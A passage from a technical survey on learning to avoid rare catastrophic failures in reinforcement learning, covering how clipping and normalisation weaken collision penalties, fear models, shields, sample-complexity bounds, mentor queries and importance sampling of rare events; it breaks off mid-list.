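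Some standard tasks hardly penalize failure. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes the reward on the final step of a fall in three simulated walking tasks. One subtracts 1, another gives zero, and the third still gives its usual "healthy" bonus of 1, minus penalties for effort and contact. The only other deterrent is losing the reward that the robot would have received by staying up.

### When the training code changes the gradient

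Even if a designer sets the right penalty for collisions, the training code can weaken its effect. Policy-gradient programs usually include safeguards against unstable updates, and several of these shrink the rare, very large signals that collisions produce.

Gradient clipping scales down any estimate above a set size. In batches of 1,000 approaches at $q = 0.5$, a limit of 1 leaves the usual −0.25 alone and cuts the rare +25 to +1. The average update becomes

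$$0.049 \times 1 - 0.951 \times 0.25 \approx -0.19,$$

although the true gradient is +1. Training therefore drifts towards not slowing. It settles at about $q = 0.1$, where the clipped updates balance, and the car then collides about once in 11,000 approaches, nearly as often as if it never slowed. Smaller steps don't help, because the average itself has the wrong sign. Larger batches do. With 60,000 approaches per batch, a single collision adds only about 0.4 to the estimate, and the average clipped update is about +0.7.

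Other common safeguards do as much damage or more:

| Treatment, at $q = 0.5$ with batches of 1,000 | Batch with no collision | Batch with one collision | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | +24.75 | +1.00 |
| Gradient clipped at 1 | −0.25 | +1.00 | −0.19 |
| Rewards clipped to between −10 and +10 | −0.25 | −0.245 | −0.25 |
| Advantages normalised within the batch | −0.50 | +0.016 | −0.47 |

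Reward clipping changes the problem by turning a penalty of 50,000 into a penalty of 10. That is far below the threshold of 10,000, so never slowing is the best policy for the clipped reward, whatever the batch size. Another version divides the rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the returns before clipping the result at 10. The standard deviation at $q = 0.5$ is about 354, so the largest penalty that survives clipping is equivalent to about 3,500 in the original units. This maximum can't exceed 5,000 at any value of $q$, which is still below the threshold, so the car again learns not to slow.

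An advantage is the return minus a baseline. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In a collision-free batch, this enlarges the small differences between slowing and not slowing, which doubles the push in the wrong direction. In a batch with a collision, the collision inflates the standard deviation and the size of the penalty cancels out, so a penalty of five million would give the same +0.016. If every batch is large enough to contain many collisions, normalisation only rescales the gradient and does no harm.

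PPO's own clipping also limits the incentive to change the policy in any one batch. With the common limit of 0.2, a batch with a collision gives no incentive to lower the probability of keeping speed from 0.5 to below 0.4, however bad the collision was. The nineteen or so collision-free batches between collisions can each raise that probability again.

These figures describe a single decision with a single parameter, and a large network with a good critic may be less affected. The settings are still worth checking in any study of rare failures. In *SafeExplorer*, for instance, a baseline called PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty for failures during training, normalises its rewards but not its failure signal. This at least keeps the failure signal out of the reward normalisation.

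### When the policy stops trying the safe action

The true gradient at the crest is $(pC-1)\,q(1-q)$, or $4q(1-q)$ with the penalty at 50,000. It is zero both when the car always slows, which is harmless, and when the car never slows. Starting from $q = 0.1$ and following the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1, the policy reaches $q = 0.5$ in about 33 updates. Starting from $q = 0.001$ takes about 2,500 updates, and starting from $q = 10^{-6}$ takes about 2.5 million.

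Collisions are not enough to correct a policy that almost never slows, even though they are about as frequent as they can be. The score for keeping speed is $-q$, so a collision at $q = 0.001$ adds only 0.05 to the estimate from a batch of 1,000, compared with 25 at $q = 0.5$. The car also slows only once per batch on average, which gives a critic very little data for learning the value of slowing. A clipped gradient, an unlucky run of batches or a poor starting policy can each produce such a policy. The return is flat and the gradient is close to zero, as they would be at a good optimum.

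The usual precaution is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. With the bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty for failure makes that policy completely safe. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves, however, that if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe. An engineer can then get a safe controller by having it always take that action after training, provided that the dynamics are deterministic and training has found the exact optimum.

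The hill-crest car behaves the same way. The best probability of slowing is $1/(1+e^{-4/\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the entropy bonus, usually called the temperature. At $\alpha = 1$ this probability is 0.98, which gives about two collisions per million approaches. At $\alpha = 4$ it is 0.73, which gives 27 per million. Without the randomness, both cars always slow. On longer tasks, a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature. The bonus is also better at preventing a stall than at ending one, because its own gradient shrinks towards zero as $q$ does.

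### When the agent forgets

Later training can overwrite what a critic has learned from a collision. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn a value for each action and usually take the action with the highest value. A DQN trains on samples from a store of past experience. Once the agent behaves well, catastrophes make up a smaller and smaller share of that store, or drop out altogether if it holds only recent data. The network's values for the dangerous states then drift, and nothing stops the agent from returning to those states. A large penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the data along with the catastrophe.

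Their simplest test puts a player on a slope that rises to the right. The player earns more for standing higher but falls off if it goes too far in either direction. The solution is to go left above some point and right below it. A DQN soon learned to avoid falling, but with continued training it ended up always moving right. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, it settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

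The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe the algorithm saves the states just before it, as many as the fear radius, in a danger store, and the earlier states of the episode in a safe store. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from both, so catastrophes stay prominent however rare they have become. The target for the DQN's value of an action is then

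$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q(s',a')$ the value of an action there and $\lambda$ the strength of the fear.

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost by adding the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, the best policy under the penalty loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward per step. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.04. The bound is useless where good behaviour requires staying close to danger, as driving in traffic does, and it doesn't limit catastrophes. A second theorem bounds the loss from an imperfect fear model. That bound tightens as the model gets more examples, but examples of rare failures accumulate slowly.

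On the slope, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20 steps, because a warning 5 steps ahead often came too late to save the pole. The fear model raised the reward in all three Atari games tested, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. It reduced catastrophes in *Asteroids* but left their rate about the same in *Seaquest*. Lipton and colleagues also tried simply replaying catastrophes more often, which did no better than the plain DQN. This suggests the benefit came from the advance warning as well as the memory.

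None of these experiments used a policy-gradient method. PPO, which is one, keeps no long-term store of experience, so forgetting seems at least as likely with it, but that is an inference. Something similar happens to the one-parameter car, although it has no network to overwrite. At a step size of 0.1, a run of 1,000 collision-free batches would lower $q$ from 0.99 to about 0.84, and only another collision would raise it again.

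Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, introduce ShieldPPO, which adds a safety filter to PPO. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the filter records the state and action in a table and blocks that combination from then on. This requires discrete states, few enough catastrophes to store, and feedback that identifies the action responsible. These are strong assumptions, as Shperberg and colleagues say. A real crash may result from a decision made many steps earlier, and a real car is never in exactly the same situation twice.

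ShieldPPO was tested on a grid where the agent earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, and the rest used one of an enormous number of possible layouts, most of them extremely rare. The agent saw a code for the layout instead of the lava itself, so it couldn't generalise from one layout to another. Over five runs, only ShieldPPO reliably reached the optimal policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Ten agents sharing one table learned about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

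The table doesn't prevent a first mistake or account for how likely a catastrophe is. After one collision at the hill crest, the car would always slow down there. Slowing is correct with a penalty of 50,000, but ShieldPPO would make the car slow even if it weren't worthwhile.

More recent work tries to give the agent a memory of danger before its first failure. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a memory network on 38 short image sequences that approach a danger and 38 that don't. They then trained an agent with PPO, penalizing it whenever its recent experience resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. The agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ended the episode, but the environment gave no penalty for it.

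Plain PPO lasted 115 steps per episode on average, out of a possible 150. With fear it lasted 129 or 135 steps when the threshold for triggering the penalty was low or medium, but 108 when it was high. The average task reward stayed at or near zero in every case, so even the agents that survived longer did not learn to reach the goal. An earlier version of the fear signal, based on single images, penalised the agent almost constantly. This made ending the episode the best option, as the theory of safe value functions predicts when rewards are negative during safe operation, and episodes shrank to 61 steps.

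### Safe but useless

A policy can also fail rarely because it doesn't attempt the task. On the lava grid, plain PPO stopped moving in most runs, probably because the same large penalties kept recurring. Two versions of an algorithm that optimises performance in bad outcomes also almost never moved, and they were the only methods that made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO. In their 2025 entropy experiments, Massiani and colleagues found that a simulated one-legged robot trained at high temperature sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

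In *PACT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw trained robots lose skills they already had. They started with diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, for two-armed robots that pick up bottles, stack blocks and pour water. They then trained these policies further to avoid hazards such as poking an object with the gripper, without giving any reward for the task. With three established training methods, success rates at picking up two bottles and handing over an apple were moderate at first and then fell. They soon dropped to almost zero with advantage-weighted regression and Q-score matching, and also declined badly with rejection fine-tuning.

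Wu and colleagues attribute two of the collapses, those of advantage-weighted regression and rejection fine-tuning, to a feedback loop. Noisy safety estimates concentrate the updates on a few unrepresentative episodes, the policy loses useful movements, and its next episodes drift further into "safe-but-unproductive regions". Without a reward for the task, nothing corrects the drift. But the missing reward can't fully explain the collapse of rejection fine-tuning, which learned only from episodes that were both safe and successful.

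PACT collapsed when Wu and colleagues imposed the full safety constraints at once, and on most tasks when they made the constraints five or ten times stronger. Tightening the constraints in stages prevented this. Averaged over seven simulated tasks, one policy's success rate rose from 45% to 73%, and its share of runs without a violation rose from 41% to 65%. Violations were common, so the experiment doesn't test rare failures. But it does show why safety scores should be reported with success rates, since a robot that never reaches the object counts as safe.

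## How much experience, and how many failures, does a learner need?

More data would reduce some of the problems described so far. Learning theory expresses how much more is needed as a sample-complexity bound, which is a number of episodes after which an algorithm will, with high probability, return a good policy. The user of the bound chooses an accuracy $\varepsilon$, which is how far the policy may fall short of the best one, and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The guarantee covers every problem of a given size, including the hardest. A lower bound is a number of episodes that any algorithm needs on at least one problem of that size. Theorists usually write these bounds as $\tilde O(\cdot)$, which drops constants and logarithms, so the formulas show how the required number of episodes grows, but not its exact value.

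### Bounds for constrained problems

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves such bounds for a constrained Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Each step has a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost must not exceed a limit $b$.

Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may earn up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy and may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may still earn $\varepsilon$ less, but it has to respect the limit. The numbers of episodes that suffice are

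$$\text{relaxed: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{strict: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right), \qquad \text{with } \zeta = \max_\pi\big(b - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The slack $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost $J_C$ of the safest policy. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 episodes and the safest policy fails once in 50,000, the slack is 0.00008.

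Slack matters because cost estimates are never exact, so the learner has to aim below the limit by some margin $\Delta$, which reduces reward. Switching from the best policy to the safest one in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes brings the expected cost at least $\Delta$ below the limit and loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. Keeping that loss to $\varepsilon/2$ requires a margin of $\Delta = \varepsilon\zeta/2H$, and the learner then has to know the cost to about that precision. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\Delta$ in the relaxed bound gives the strict bound, up to a constant factor.

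The algorithm counts how often each action leads to each next state and builds a model from the counts. It then raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of actions it has seldom tried, so that it tries them. Both results match known lower bounds, so a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one when small violations are allowed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same factor of $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for tasks that continue without episodes. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), which describes situations by numerical features instead of listing them, also measures difficulty by the slack.

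"Zero violation" in these papers means only that the expected cost stays within the limit, so failures can still happen. Setting the limit to zero wouldn't fix this, because the slack would also be zero and the strict bound would be infinite.

### What the bounds mean for a failure of one in 10,000

Suppose the cost is 1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so that expected cost equals failure probability. The limit is one failure in 10,000 episodes. In the relaxed setting, $\varepsilon$ must be about that small too, because $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would allow a policy that fails in 1% of episodes. Even $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$ allows failures at twice the limit, and it makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ equal to 100 million. With that $\varepsilon$, the relaxed formula gives 2 trillion episodes for a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps.

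In the strict setting, the designer can choose a coarser $\varepsilon$, say 0.1, because it now applies only to the reward. But the slack can't exceed the limit, because a failure rate can't be below zero. With $\zeta = 1/10{,}000$, the strict formula gives 20 quadrillion episodes for the same toy problem.

These figures are too pessimistic for most rare failures. In the hill crest example, the learner has to distinguish a car that never slows, which fails with probability $p$, from one that always slows, which never fails. This requires estimating the failure probability with an error below $p$. Hoeffding's inequality, the generic bound for averages, uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, and it requires $\ln(1/\delta)/2p^2$ episodes. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is only about $p$ for a rare event, and requires about $8\ln(1/\delta)/3p$ episodes.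 The requirement therefore grows as $1/p$ instead of $1/p^2$, which at $p = 1/10{,}000$ reduces it by a factor of nearly 2,000.

Few actions are perfectly safe, so a learner can instead test whether an action fails more often than some tolerance $\mu$. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a sequential test for this. After each try, the test compares how probable the results so far would be at a failure probability of $\mu$ and at a lower value $\mu'$. It rejects the action once the results are at least $1/\alpha$ times as probable at $\mu$ as at $\mu'$, where $\alpha$ caps the chance of rejecting an action whose failure probability is $\mu'$ or less. By the paper's formula, rejecting an unsafe action takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu')$ tries on average, where the divergence $\mathrm{kl}$ measures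 how easily data can separate the two probabilities.

| What the learner has to establish, with $\delta$ or $\alpha$ at 5% | Episodes | Failures in that many episodes, at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability to within 1/10,000, by the generic bound | 150 million | 15,000 |
| The same, using the variance | 80,000 | 8 |
| At least one failure seen | 30,000 | 3 |
| One in 10,000 as opposed to half of that | 155,000 | 16 |
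| One in 10,000 as opposed to nine-tenths of that | 5.6 million | 560 |

The number of failures a learner needs depends on the precision required and hardly at all on how rare the failures are. About 16 failures are enough to distinguish a failure rate from half that rate, whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in a million. Rarer failures take more episodes to collect, 155,000 at the first rate and 15.5 million at the second.

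Liu and colleagues' algorithm uses the variance when it adjusts rewards and costs, so it may learn about rare failures faster than the theorem guarantees. Their lower bounds don't rule this out, because those bounds concern the hardest problem of each size. The constants are large, though. In a task with three states, two actions and two steps, the adjustment to an action's estimated cost would stay above 1/10,000 until the learner had tried that action more than 50 million times, even if the variance were zero.

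### What the bounds leave out

$S$ counts every distinguishable situation as a separate state. For a car that sees the road through cameras, such situations will always outnumber episodes, so the bound is useless. A neural network avoids this problem by treating similar situations alike, which may speed up learning or may group a dangerous situation with harmless ones. Liu and colleagues exclude function approximation, which includes neural networks, from their theorem.

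Their algorithm also differs from a policy-gradient method because it repeatedly computes the best policy for its current model, whereas a policy-gradient method changes its current policy in small steps. The hill-crest car that has almost stopped slowing still barely improves, even with plenty of collisions in its data. Any such failure of optimisation adds to the error included in the bounds.

States the learner never visits are another gap. The algorithm favors actions it has seldom tried, whereas PPO tries them only through the randomness of its policy. Even with the algorithm's exploration, a situation that arises in one episode in 10,000 takes 10,000 episodes on average to appear once. The relaxed guarantee can hold even if the learner knows nothing about such situations, because they contribute so little to the average. A policy can fail every time in a situation with probability $\varepsilon$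 and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. If the situation becomes common after deployment, the guarantee no longer applies.

The theorem also falls short of a usable controller in two ways. The algorithm takes the slack as an input, so the designer has to know in advance how safe the safest policy is. It also returns a mixture, which picks one of the policies from training at random for each episode. The mixture stays within the limit, but any one of those policies might exceed it if deployed alone.

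### Counting failures instead of episodes

On a real robot, the number of failures matters more than the number of episodes, and a learner that accepts no risk can learn with very few failures. Castellano and colleagues study an agent that permanently drops an action after its first failure. An action with failure probability $\mu_a$ takes $1/\mu_a$ tries on average to fail, and it causes exactly one failure.

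They extend the idea to sequences of decisions, where the damage may come several steps after the mistake. Their algorithm marks a state and action as unsafe if they cause damage directly, or if they can lead to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. The expected number of samples needed to find everything unsafe grows in proportion to $SA/\rho$, where $\rho$ is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. With 1,000 pairs of states and actions and $\rho = 1/10{,}000$, that is 10 million samples, before including a factor for the delay and a logarithm. The number again scales as $1/p$ rather than $1/p^2$. This result requires some action that never fails. In traffic, every action has some tiny chance of ending in a crash, so an agent following this rule would eventually reject all of them.

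*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) adds up the violations at every step of training. Each state has a cost, which the agent observes with noise, and the violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues let safe episodes offset unsafe ones in their total, but this total allows no offsetting. Over $T$ steps it grows at most as $\sqrt{ST}$, and no algorithm that also earns a near-optimal reward on every problem can do better in the worst case. The worst cases involve states just over the threshold, because noise makes them hard to distinguish from safe ones.

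For collisions, by contrast, the total violation is at most on the order of $S/c + S^2AH^2$ however long training lasts, provided every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a margin $c$. The second term bounds the violation from surprises, when an action leads to a state it has never led to before. There can be at most $S^2AH$ surprises, and each can cause violations in at most one episode of $H$ steps. At the hill crest, the only relevant surprise is the first collision, after which the car always slows.

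The algorithm looks for actions with no chance of leading to danger, which causes the same difficulty in traffic as before, but with a worse outcome. In a state where it finds no such action, it ignores the costs and maximises the reward. If every manoeuvre had gone wrong once in a car's experience, the algorithm would choose between them without regard to safety.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bounds the failures of an agent that avoids actions rated too dangerous by a safety critic, which deliberately overestimates danger. If the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ during training, total failures over $T$ steps grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{SAT}$. The failure rate therefore falls towards zero, although the total can keep rising.

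This bound is weak when failures are rare. A careless agent that fails with probability $p$ at each step fails about $pT$ times in $T$ steps, and $\sqrt{SAT}$ is smaller than that only once $T$ exceeds $SA/p^2$. At the hill crest, with one state, two actions and $p = 1/10{,}000$, that takes 200 million approaches. A car that never slows would have about 20,000 collisions by then, and until that point the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner has fewer. The method may well do better in practice, since the bound is a worst case. In simulated robot tasks where failures were common, Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few early failures when they set the permitted failure probability to zero, because the critic's first estimates were poor.

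### A limit on the chance of any failure

An alternative to bounding an expected cost is to require that a whole episode stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived a gradient for this requirement:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G_{\text{safe}} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

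where $G_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, so the learner updates only on its successes.

At the hill crest with $q = 0.5$, the true gradient is $p/4$. Safe approaches contribute +0.5 when the car slows and −0.5 when it keeps its speed. These nearly cancel, leaving a small gradient because collisions remove a few of the −0.5 terms. The variance of a one-episode estimate is $4/p^2$, or 400 million, times the squared gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from $G_{\text{safe}}$ makes the contribution of safe approaches zero and that of each collision +0.5, which lowers the ratio to $2/p$, or 20,000. The gap between $1/p^2$ and $1/p$ thus appears in the gradient as well as in the bounds, and subtracting the constant baseline removes it in this example.

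Chen and colleagues tested the plain version on a point that had to cross a square map to a goal without touching five circular obstacles. They added the safety probability to the return with a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 6$, the agent learned a safe route in 40,000 episodes, but the hardest setting took 2 million. Higher weights gave safer policies with lower rewards. The obstacles were in the way on every run, so learning to avoid a rare hazard could take far more episodes. Chen and colleagues also measured safety on 1,000 episodes per policy, too few to detect a failure probability of one in 10,000. Their follow-up, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, adds an algorithm that adjusts the weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

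### Can a learner avoid even the first failure?

A learner that can discover danger only by failing must fail at least once. Bharadhwaj and colleagues make this point about any agent whose only safety signal is whether a failure has occurred, and Xiong and colleagues make it about any agent that starts without knowing which actions are safe. Guarantees of fewer failures than this rely on outside knowledge.

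The knowledge a learner starts with is often a policy already known to be safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines two papers whose algorithms satisfy initially unknown constraints throughout learning. Both papers assume that the agent starts with a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin, that someone periodically resets the agent, and that it observes the safety costs. For a car, always braking at crests would be such a policy. The agent can start from it and speed up only as far as its data justify.

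Recorded data can also replace dangerous trials. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy entirely on a fixed dataset, first to minimise a safety penalty and then to maximise reward, while keeping it close to the policy that produced the data. Training itself causes no failures, but any failures in the dataset had to happen to somebody first. If the dataset contains none, the learner has no information about failures, like the hill-crest car after a collision-free batch.

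In a simulator, where the first failure does no harm, outside knowledge is useful for deciding where to look for failures. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options, and no choice affects the next. Suppose the learner is allowed to cause catastrophes while exploring but must then settle on an option that almost never does. If the designer tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 uses, each catastrophe needs a penalty of about 10,000, compared with ordinary rewards of up to 1. In a generic bound, the number of trials grows with the square of the range between the largest penalty and the largest reward. Now suppose the learner also has a rough guess at which situations lead to catastrophe, and the guess gives each of them at least a tenth of its true share. The learner can then sample situations from the guess, reweight the results and cap the penalties. For an accuracy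 of 0.1, this shrinks the range from about 10,000 to 12 and cuts the number of trials in the bound by a factor of about 700,000. The method works only if the guess covers the dangerous situations of every option, including situations nobody has thought of.

The learner's remaining option is to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that gets a single, endless run in which any mistake may be irreparable. At each step it either acts or queries a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The share of steps on which it needs the mentor should shrink toward zero over time.

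Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of queries to its mentor falls toward zero is, in some environments, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from a query in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 queries, at least 99% of the sections never get a query, and there the agent has to guess between two actions. A wrong guess carries at most a one in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and one in 40,000 on average. If the agent guesses wrong half the time, its chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is about four in a million, even though each individual risk looks negligible.

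The result turns positive under two further assumptions. The first is local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as good in the current one, and the difference shrinks in proportion to the distance between the situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard setting without catastrophes. The agent then keeps a weight on every candidate policy and queries the mentor at random moments to update the weights. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take its proposed action in a similar enough situation. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. The regret and the rate of queries both go to zero.

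The regret and the fraction of steps with a query go to zero very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. With ten numbers, halving the regret takes about two million times as many steps. Over a billion steps, the formula for queries gives about 600 million, or 60% of the steps, so the agent would still rely heavily on its mentor. Local generalisation is also a strong assumption on a road, where a dry surface and an icy one can look almost the same. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a driver who sometimes crashes may crash as well.

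The 2024 paper covers only settings where the agent's actions have no lasting effects unless they cause a catastrophe. It leaves open whether an agent can also learn to earn a high reward where actions do have lasting effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can. The agent acts in a Markov decision process with infinitely many states and no resets, and both its regret and its number of queries to a mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. Like the agent in the 2024 paper, it relies on the mentor and on transferring knowledge between similar states.

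## Can a simulator show failures more often without distorting what is learned?

If a simulator puts a stopped vehicle beyond every tenth crest, the learner has plenty of collisions to learn from. But the data then overstate how common the hazard is, and the best policy depends on its true frequency. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to episodes the simulator produces too often and more to those it produces too rarely.

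Let $x$ be the conditions of an episode, $P(x)$ their true probability and $\hat P(x)$ their probability in the simulator. For any quantity $f(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)] = \sum_x P(x) f(x) = \sum_x \hat P(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{\hat P(x)}\, f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[w(x) f(x)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{\hat P(x)}.$$

The weighted average over simulated episodes therefore equals the plain average over real ones, as long as the simulator gives some probability to every episode that can really happen. In training, $f$ is the episode's contribution to the policy gradient.

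### A vehicle beyond every tenth crest

If the vehicle appears in 10% of episodes, those episodes get a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and clear-road episodes get 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. At $q = 0.5$, this weighting reduces a collision's contribution to the gradient from 25,000 to 25. Collisions happen in 5% of episodes, so they add 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 on average, the same as at their natural rate.

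The estimate is much less noisy because each batch of 1,000 episodes now contains about 50 collisions that each add 0.025, instead of an occasional collision that adds 25. The standard error of the collision term falls from about 5.6 to about 0.17. Ordinary sampling would need batches of about a million episodes to match that.

| Episodes with a stopped vehicle | Weight of those episodes | Weight of clear-road episodes | Standard error of the gradient estimate (true value +1) |
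|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (natural rate) | 1 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| 83% | 0.00012 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.36 |

The best rate at $q = 0.5$ is 83%. At higher $q$, clear roads become the rare event, and their large weights make the estimates noisy again. Weighting also makes gradient clipping far less harmful. When a vehicle appears in 10% of episodes, a clipping limit of 1 reduces some estimates slightly but almost never leaves one with the wrong sign.

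The car's mistakes still become rarer as it improves. At $q = 0.99$ and a 10% rate, a batch of 1,000 contains one collision on average, and 37% of batches contain none, which pushes the policy the wrong way. The best rate at this $q$ is 98%, which gives about ten collisions per batch. If the car improves much further, collisions become rare again even with a vehicle beyond every crest.

### Learning how often to show the event

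In the example, the best rate depends on quantities that a designer would not know in advance. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) shows how to learn a rate during training. It defines a rare event as a jump into a set of states that the agent's own actions never lead to, that the environment can force the agent into, and that together have a large effect on the policy's expected return. The stopped vehicle fits this definition, but a collision doesn't, because it depends on what the car does.

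Their algorithm, REASA, starts by triggering the rare event half the time. At each step it takes the policy's action, samples whether the event happens at the current rate, and uses the weighted outcome to correct its estimate of the state's value. It also keeps running estimates of how much rare events ($T$) and ordinary events ($U$) contribute to that value. It sets the new rate to $|T|/(|T|+|U|)$, within limits that keep both kinds of event occurring. For the car at $q = 0.5$, $T$ is about −2.5 and $U$ about −0.5, so the rate would settle at 83%.

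Frank and colleagues tested REASA on random problems with ten ordinary states and a rare event of probability 0.001. REASA was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even when the ordinary method was given 2,300 steps for each step REASA took. They also simulated a telecommunications network joining ten cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. REASA raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days and soon reached a stable estimate of the network's value, while the ordinary method needed longer runs to reach the same value.

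REASA only evaluates a fixed policy. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, extended the same rule to learning a policy with Q-learning, the method behind DQNs. They proved that the version with a table of values converges to the optimal policy. Their agent decides where to run a mobile user's computing service and where to keep a backup, when servers fail in 1% of time slots. In one state, with nine possible locations, the learned values were −15 for a backup on another server, −75 for no backup, and −81 for a backup on the same server as the service. The learned policies had lower average costs than those from ordinary Q-learning and much lower costs during failures, though with several backup locations their costs were higher in normal periods.

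That comparison probably overstates the benefit of importance sampling. Siew and colleagues report that the ordinary learners learned policies that were close to random. Q-learning can handle an event with a probability of 1% in a small problem, so those learners may have needed more training or better settings.

### Changing the sampling as the policy changes

Basing the rate on the expected return works better for evaluation than for policy-gradient training. As the car gets safer, collisions account for less of its expected return, so at $q = 0.99$ the vehicle would appear in only about 5% of episodes under REASA's rule. The gradient estimate is least noisy when the vehicle appears in 98% of episodes.

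*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) directly targets the variance of the gradient estimate by alternating between two updates. The first update simulates an episode under the current sampling distribution, weights it by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated probability, and updates the policy. It uses a separate step size for each parameter because rare episodes can produce far larger gradients than ordinary ones. The second update adjusts the sampling distribution to reduce the variance. The paper proves that the method converges to a locally optimal policy if, among other conditions, the sampling distribution never rules out a possible event and the policy stays in a well-behaved region around the optimum. Under these conditions, a poor sampling distribution only slows convergence.

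Researchers tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. OFFER learned to make about 80% of episodes rare ones when the policy could observe which kind of episode it was in, and about 90% when it couldn't. The 90% figure is close to what simple arithmetic suggests, since a 1% event with 1,000 times the penalty accounts for about 91% of the average penalty if both kinds of episode are equally hard.

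In the version with observable events, an ordinary policy gradient improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. OFFER improved more slowly in normal episodes but did much better on average. It also learned to keep a simulated robot arm away from a wall that was only occasionally close, which the ordinary method did not learn to do.

Low variance is still only a stand-in for fast learning. Paul and colleagues' fingerprint policy optimisation chooses the distribution that it predicts will improve the next policy most. Each round has five steps:

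1. Choose a distribution for the hidden conditions, such as the chance of damage.
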